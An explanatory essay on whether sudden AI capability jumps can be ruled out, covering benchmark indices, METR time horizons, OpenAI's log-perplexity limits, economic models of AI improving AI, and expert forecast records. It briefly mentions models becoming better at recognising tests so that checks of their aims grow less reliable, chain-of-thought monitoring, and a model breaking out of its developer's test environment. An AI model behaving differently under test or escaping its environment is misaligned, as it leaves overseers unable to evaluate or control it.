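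The index is also too imprecise to reveal small jumps. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of almost seven points equals nearly half a year of progress at the current rate, so a single release could be several months ahead of the trend and no one could confirm it.

Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, rose much faster in 2026. It consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The best ECI score would have risen by only seven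 or eight points in those six months.

These results are compatible because most of the puzzles in a test like ARC-AGI-3 may be about equally hard. A small improvement can then take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving most. An index of many benchmarks, such as the ECI, rises steadily because scores on different tests rise sharply at different times. A dangerous ability is more like a single test than an average of many, so a steady rise in the ECI is weak evidence that a particular dangerous ability will not appear suddenly.

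The scale a forecaster uses also matters. A straight line through the March and July scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have projected about 40% for early September, well below the actual result. But forecasters often plot percentages as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which makes going from 1% to 10% count as much as going from 90% to 99%. A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores projects roughly 65%, very close to the actual result. However, it is easy to choose the right scale after seeing the result, and two points are not much of a trend. In March there was no trend at all, and a forecaster could easily have read a score of 0.5% as a sign that the ability was years away.

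### Trends that became steeper

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If a dangerous attack takes eight times as long as the tasks that models can complete now, models would become able to complete it in two years on the slower trend and 14 months on the faster one. Two models have since exceeded both trends, which suggests that even 14 months could be too long an estimate.

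METR, a research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, has the best-known record of this kind. It gives models tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, fits a curve to each model's success rates, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

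Forecasts based on these figures depend heavily on the starting date of the trend. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. That is the difference between growing less than fourfold in a year and growing about 17-fold. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At the faster rate, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, so the correction affects forecasts far less than the starting date does.

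METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR could then underestimate a real jump or mistake a few lucky successes for one. A claim that no rapid gain has occurred therefore becomes hardest to check as models become capable of work lasting several days.

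Forecasters should not cite the faster growth in both ECI and time horizons since 2024 as two independent confirmations of acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* warns that the same measurement error could explain both, because researchers design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. It also compares ECI with IQ scores, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 85 to 100. If the size of an ECI point depends on how Epoch's model spaces the scores, "15 points a year" does not show that ability is growing at a constant rate. Neither objection shows that the acceleration is false.

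*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a statistical test for trends that are getting steeper. The test smooths the data, fits a curve, and looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. On simulated data with little noise, it detected 95% of real cases and raised false alarms in 5% of the others. With heavy noise, it detected 85% and raised false alarms in 15%. If only one series in a hundred contained a real case, about 95% of the alarms in heavy noise would be false. The criterion is also a problem because ordinary exponential growth meets it, and Orban acknowledges that a positive value does not guarantee shorter doubling times. The test has not yet been shown to work on real AI scores, which rarely form a long, consistent series.

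### OpenAI's record of prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company tracks the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and code. Log-perplexity is the loss in a scaling law, so a lower value means better predictions. The Hindustan Times reported that the test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training.

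The third column of this table converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token, the small piece of text or code it has to predict. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, the standard choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
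| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The changes look small because they are averages per token, but as with the 20-step task, small gains at each step can add up. Over a passage of 20 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. The expected window is also closer than it may seem, since the change from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

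For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems. According to Pachocki, results began to arrive one after another once the company moved to the model that scored 0.76. He also links scores below 0.8 to major new abilities in cybersecurity. But he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

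This makes the record a poor basis for ruling out a particular danger. A developer might correctly forecast that its next model will score 0.70 and still not know whether that model can design a pathogen. Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale, and Pachocki's own account supports this. Pachocki also matched the abilities in the table to scores afterwards, so they do not test whether log-perplexity can predict anything. He did make his forecast for the next window in advance, but he named no ability, so it is hard to prove wrong.

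thezvi, who quotes Yudkowsky's reply, doubts that the lower log-perplexity caused the gain in mathematics. Many things about the models were improving at the same time, and the two could have gone together without one producing the other. He also points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, ECI rose from about 126 to 152. Someone who had watched only log-perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress, which thezvi attributes mainly to training after the pretraining phase and to the shift to reasoning models. The curve then fell steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

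The flat stretch could partly be an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, each contains more to predict, and a model of the same quality would score about 1.00 instead of 0.91. The change could then hide real progress. Toby Ord, co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. thezvi thinks this unlikely, but he notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

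### Limits based on log-perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. He also wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate models that enter the 0.68–0.70 window, and how to probe their safety cases for weaknesses, by the time anyone first uses those models. PYMNTS noted that he set no first limit and no date.

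The proposal is a way to take precautions without knowing which ability to expect. Pachocki predicts that as models enter the next window, they will become better at recognising tests and the main methods of checking their aims will become less reliable. Capability tests could therefore become less useful just as new abilities appear. Developers can measure prediction error without relying on the model to show its full ability in a test, and before the later training that brings out many abilities.

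OpenAI lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test data and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Prediction error does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity.
- Nobody knows the floor, the part of the data that no model could ever predict.

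Microsoft has shown that the comparison problem can be solved in at least one case. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that this was close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two figures were directly comparable because the companies use the same tokenizer. Other developers use different tokenizers, so he suggested measuring the error per byte of text, which removes the effect of token length. Developers would still need a shared set of test data. If the test data is a company's own code, a developer could also stay within a limit by training less on code while its model improved in biology.

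The third weakness is the most serious for anyone using the measure to rule out a jump in capabilities. Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 not to train a model with a log-perplexity much below GPT-4's. If OpenAI's graph is accurate, that limit might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable than GPT-4. Such a limit would need to be combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposes, and those measurements would have to detect gains made after pretraining.

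How much a given improvement matters depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error a model could still eliminate. If it is 0.30, the same step removes about 17%. Near the floor, the curve will flatten even if models keep improving, and a forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown. Pachocki expects that smaller reductions in log-perplexity will then correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

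Ajeya Cotra of METR, who studies AI risk, welcomed the publication. She called log-perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and hoped other companies would follow. A colleague of hers, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because developers keep getting better models from the same amount of compute. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on log-perplexity would catch those gains if they came from pretraining. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Microsoft supported sharing scores, but neither OpenAI's post nor the news coverage described any other developer agreeing to a limit.

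Pachocki does not rule out a jump in the trend. He thinks AI could do for pretraining research what it did for mathematics, and that an "avalanche" of advances could come as early as 2027. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and in smaller part to automation, but it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If that contribution grows, a line fitted to the years when people did nearly all the research will underestimate the pace of progress.

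## Economic models of AI improving AI

Economists have modeled recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps produce more capable AI. Some people use these models to rule out runaway improvement, arguing that new ideas get harder to find or that computing power will run short. Others reply that neither obstacle is certain to be large enough to prevent it.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that this does not follow, because even if AI did all the research, each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed down. They examine when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning it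 keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

### The basic loop

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

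While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. But if AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose r is 0.7 and there is no duplication. The next doubling of efficiency takes about 2.7 times as much work as the last. The AI researchers do twice as much work per month, so it takes 1.35 times as long. In general:

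length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress therefore slows down when r is below 1, as with r = 0.7, and speeds up when r is above 1. With r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Duplicated work makes the doubling time change less from one doubling to the next, but it does not move the threshold of r = 1.

If efficiency has been doubling every eight months and full automation immediately makes research eight times as fast, the first doubling after automation takes one month.

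| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | the same | 5.0 months | 10.0 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

An r of 0.7 rules out a runaway, but it allows five doublings, a 32-fold gain, in ten months instead of the 40 they would have taken at the old pace. Progress would not return to the old pace until the eighth doubling, after a 128-fold gain in 20 months. To rule out a rapid gain, a forecaster therefore also has to show that automation would not speed up research much at the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden, treats this initial speed-up separately from r. It also estimates how far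 software can improve before reaching its effective limits, because even a loop with a high r stops there.

Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into about nine months. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the standard equations make such a vertical rise look too easy. It could happen only if the time between one system and the successor it helps to build shrank towards zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten this time any further. He also gives examples of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical.

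Ruling out a vertical rise eliminates very few of the scenarios that matter for precautions. Suppose each doubling requires a new round of training that takes at least a week. With r = 1.2, the doubling time would shrink to a week at about the 14th doubling, by which time efficiency would have risen about 8,000-fold in seven months. Ord also points out that these models include AI labour becoming cheaper but not AI becoming more intelligent. They may therefore understate what the loop could do.

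### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so the estimates of r come from years when people did most of the work. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure effort as a spending-weighted average of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. They assume that effort tripled each year, because staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

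Published estimates of efficiency growth, meaning how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability, vary much more. For pretraining, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year, while Hans Gundlach and colleagues found different rates for small and large models. For the whole development process, a 2025 estimate is 3.5-fold per year and one Ho published in 2026 is tenfold.

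| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r, if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they do not rule out a runaway. They also depend on how fast research effort is growing, which is uncertain. With a threefold efficiency gain, r would be 1.6 if effort doubled each year and 0.6 if it grew sixfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests effort may now be growing faster than the historical figures imply.

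To rule out a runaway on the grounds that ideas are getting harder to find, a forecaster has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the AI's capacity for research. With r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but progress still accelerates because the AI can do twice as much work. People often argue that rising difficulty makes a runaway unlikely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises a version of this argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who say that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. Research on other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, also finds that steady progress required ever more researchers.

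Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, concluded that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating after full automation, even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden's later paper models the speed and size of the acceleration in more detail. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent measurements of r.

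### When research needs computing power

The basic model assumes that more research labour is enough to produce more research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, many of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

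Economists describe how far one input can replace another with this function:

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is research labour, and a sets the importance of computing power. Y, K and L all start at 1. If p is negative, each input is of limited use without more of the other. If labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, L^p approaches zero, and output can't exceed a^(1/p) times its starting level. With a = 0.5 and p = −0.5, the ceiling is 4.

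| p | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 30 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to p when p is close to zero, so a forecaster who relies on it needs an accurate estimate of p. The ceiling also depends on a. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the weight instead of half, the ceiling at p = −0.5 falls from 4 to 2.25.

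A ceiling on research output would also stop a runaway that the basic model predicts. Once additional AI researchers no longer help, research proceeds at a constant rate while ideas keep getting harder to find. With r = 1.2 and no duplicated work, each doubling then takes 1.78 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. But research could still reach four times its original speed before hitting the ceiling, which could take a model past a dangerous threshold sooner than expected.

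Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Noahpinion, expects each AI researcher to do roughly 50 times as much per week as a person, by working much faster and around the clock. He also thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved quickly because it could check its answers and practise on thousands of problems. In the function above, with a = 0.5 and p = −0.5, 50 times the labour would raise output only about threefold. Patel's conclusion therefore depends on p being higher than −0.5, or on AI researchers finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

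### Why estimates of p disagree

In principle, AI companies' spending shows how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose the price of chips halves relative to wages. If p is −0.5, a cost-minimising company uses about 1.6 times as much computing power per researcher, so its spending on chips falls relative to wages. If p is 0.5, it uses four times as much, so its spending on chips rises relative to wages.

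Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried this approach in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They say that the data are poor and that it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as final training runs get larger.

Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its largest model also takes ten times as much computing power to train. The company can run ten times as many experiments if small tests are enough, but no more than before if useful tests have to be nearly as large as the final model. In the second case, each experiment may cost more even though chips are cheaper. An economist could then read the same spending records as evidence that labour replaces computing power easily or that it hardly does so. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour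 and computing power to research teams. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence that computing power is hard to replace. They find that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some better methods help only in large training runs. In an extreme case, AI researchers could discover an excellent algorithm that would be useless until the developer had enough chips to run it at scale. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if chips stopped arriving, researchers might look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

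Better software also lets some experiments run on less compute, so a company can do more research on the same chips. If the compute needed per experiment fell as quickly as AI labour grew, the limit that compute sets on research would keep rising. A compute bottleneck is therefore a strong reason to expect a slowdown only if the necessary experiments continue to need a lot of compute.

The number of chips will not stay fixed either, because more capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues say that this is already happening and could speed up progress even if the software loop is weak. They also say it faces limits such as electricity, capital and local opposition to data centres. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

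### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available estimates in one condition. Progress is self-sustaining if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability

The calculation assumes a return to research, r, of 1. Doubling a model's training compute has historically added about 4.5 points to its ECI score, and the calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency does the same. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means each point would have to add about 15%.

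To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start and later made them four times as productive, a figure taken from a survey of Anthropic's staff. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which implies that doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%. Self-sustaining progress requires a 100% increase. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be getting stronger.

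On these figures, the loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs. Different assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, r = 1 | 0.56 |
| Gain of 1.4- to 2-fold, r = 1 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Fourfold gain in labour that makes up a third of research effort, r = 1 | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain, r = 2.1 | 1.18 |
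| Twofold gain over the last 4 points alone, r = 1 | 1.13 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. In one earlier estimate, salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models, so making staff more productive should raise total research effort by less than the productivity gain. But the tenfold estimate of yearly efficiency growth gives r = 2.1, which would put the loop above the threshold. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. In the last row of the table, productivity doubles over the first 12 points and again over the last four, so the overall average is unchanged but the loop is self-sustaining at the end.

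A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, an initial improvement leads to a second one 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. At 0.8 the total would be five times the original, and at 0.9 ten times. A developer could therefore be right that its research is not self-sustaining and still reach a capability threshold much earlier than it planned.

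In a research note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming. The data they most want from AI companies includes how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

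### Naam's case that the gap is larger

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". That would put its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, well below the published calibration of 0.56. The lower productivity gains in the table give values similar to Naam's, which makes the two estimates easier to reconcile.

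Naam's main evidence that researchers still have to guide AI closely comes from OpenAI's research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If successes were independent, they would complete a chain of 20 such tasks only about 5% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Based on the relationship between ECI and METR's time horizons, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach 80% on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so part of the gap may come from that difference.

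This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole research process alone, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up, since a system that needs a person's help every 15 minutes can still make that person much more productive. Noahpinion contrasts Naam's argument with METR's November 2026 finding that AI probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Automation may also run out of easy improvements. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could keep making progress at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. Newer models may do better, since thezvi reported a large jump with GPT-6.2 on a similar test.

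Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. If two algorithms each account for half the cost of training, making one of them a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a "growth spurt", which would end unless AI also learned to improve the other algorithm. They think AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with new designs.

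### Slow adoption and fast progress inside a company

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because businesses and institutions need time to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. Survey evidence fits this view so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Noahpinion adds that adoption can be uneven, because a technology often spreads quickly in a particular use once it is good enough to be worth buying.

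If this argument is right, it rules out a sudden transformation of the whole economy. It is much weaker evidence against rapid progress at an AI developer, which can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the software loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. They think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that raise economic output.

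Slow adoption could still weaken the loop by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, although investors have so far financed much of the companies' spending in advance. How much slow adoption helps rule out a threat scenario depends on whether the harm requires customers to use the AI. AI can replace most office workers within a year only if employers adopt it, but a model could break out of its developer's test environment, or a thief could steal a newly trained model, before it has any customers.

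## Expert forecasts and their track record

When trend lines and economic models leave a question open, organisations often ask people for a probability. There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to extrapolate from, but a researcher can ask fifty biologists how likely one is. If the typical answer is 0.3% a year, a developer may decide that the scenario can wait. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many such surveys. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts like this without stating them. Writing these forecasts down lets other people check them.

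### How a group arrives at a low probability

In a survey, experts answer separately and the organisers usually report the median. Panels range from the 18 people in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey about faster AI research, to several hundred. A forecasting tournament asks questions that will have clear answers and scores participants once the answers are known. On a prediction platform, people can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The platform Metaculus combines its members' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a wisdom-of-crowds average.

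The median forecast can make a divided group of experts look confident. If 60 of 100 experts estimate a 0.1% chance of some danger and the other 40 estimate 5%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 2.1%. A developer who looks only at the median would dismiss a danger that 40 of the experts take seriously.

Experts may not be able to foresee progress in their own field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also gives reasons for optimism. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and a combined forecast is usually much better than a randomly chosen individual's.

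Many panels include superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, showed that organisers can identify such people by scoring their forecasts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters made up about 1.5% of a self-selected pool. Most qualified by forecasting geopolitical events, not AI.

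The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 1%. A forecaster who says 0.1% every time can expect a total score only about 0.008 worse than one who correctly says 1%, while each event that happens adds almost 1 to either forecaster's total. Someone can therefore become a superforecaster without showing that events they give a 0.1% chance happen less often than events they give 1%, and ruling out dangerous capability gains often depends on that difference.

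A single probability can also hide how little the forecaster knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides nobody has seen. A person asked how confident they are that a star will come up might reasonably answer 1/6, counting only the star they know about, but 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up, since the three unseen sides might also have stars. Anyone who wants to rule out a star needs the higher number, but most surveys ask for only one.

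### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in these dangers. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone forecast again after more debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

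The specialists gave higher risk estimates, especially for AI in the long run, and four months of debate changed little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because accuracy feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

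Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
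| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress, which on tests such as MATH landed in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year the forecasts of machine learning researchers had improved, but those of superforecasters were still too low. It says the superforecasters missed by the most, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts did even worse.

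Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Predicting no change works well on such questions but badly on AI tests, so a good overall record is weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges AI.

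### What a miss is worth

Suppose Ann gives an event a 2% chance and Ben gives it 20%, and it happens. Ben thought the event ten times as likely as Ann did, so the evidence favours his judgement over hers by 10 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally should now put about 91% weight on Ben and 9% on Ann. If Ann then gives the next event a 1% chance and Ben gives it 10%, the observer's estimate should be 9.2%, instead of the 5.5% that equal weights would give.

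If the event had not happened, Ann would have gained much less. She gave a non-event 98% and Ben gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. It would take about 11 non-events like this to offset one event that Ann had called very unlikely. A long record without such events is therefore weaker support for a low probability than it appears.

The same method can compare the two groups in the tournament. The Olympiad result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, and the other three results favour them by 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 to 1. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, but multiplying them assumes the questions are independent. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that was likely to be wrong on every question.

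Suppose Ann and Ben face four questions, with Ann giving 2% and Ben 20% on each, as before, and all four events happen. If the questions were independent, the evidence would favour Ben by 10,000 to 1. Now suppose instead that fast progress makes all four events certain and slow progress makes them impossible. The first event shows that progress is fast, so the other three add no evidence and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If the events depend less strongly on the pace of progress, each having an 80% chance if it is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow, the ratio is about 19 to 1. The tournament's true ratio is likewise between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably closer to the low end. It would be 3.7 to 1 if the Olympiad medal implied the other three results.

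These ratios only compare forecasters with each other. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad, but both groups gave a gold-level result less than a one-in-eleven chance. Anyone who had used the experts' forecast to rule out that result would have been wrong.

### The virology test that a model had already passed

The consequences of such a miss are clearest in a study of AI and biological weapons that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained particular abilities, including matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that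 have gone wrong.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most participants expected AI to match them after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, in testing conducted with SecureBio. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another of the listed abilities.

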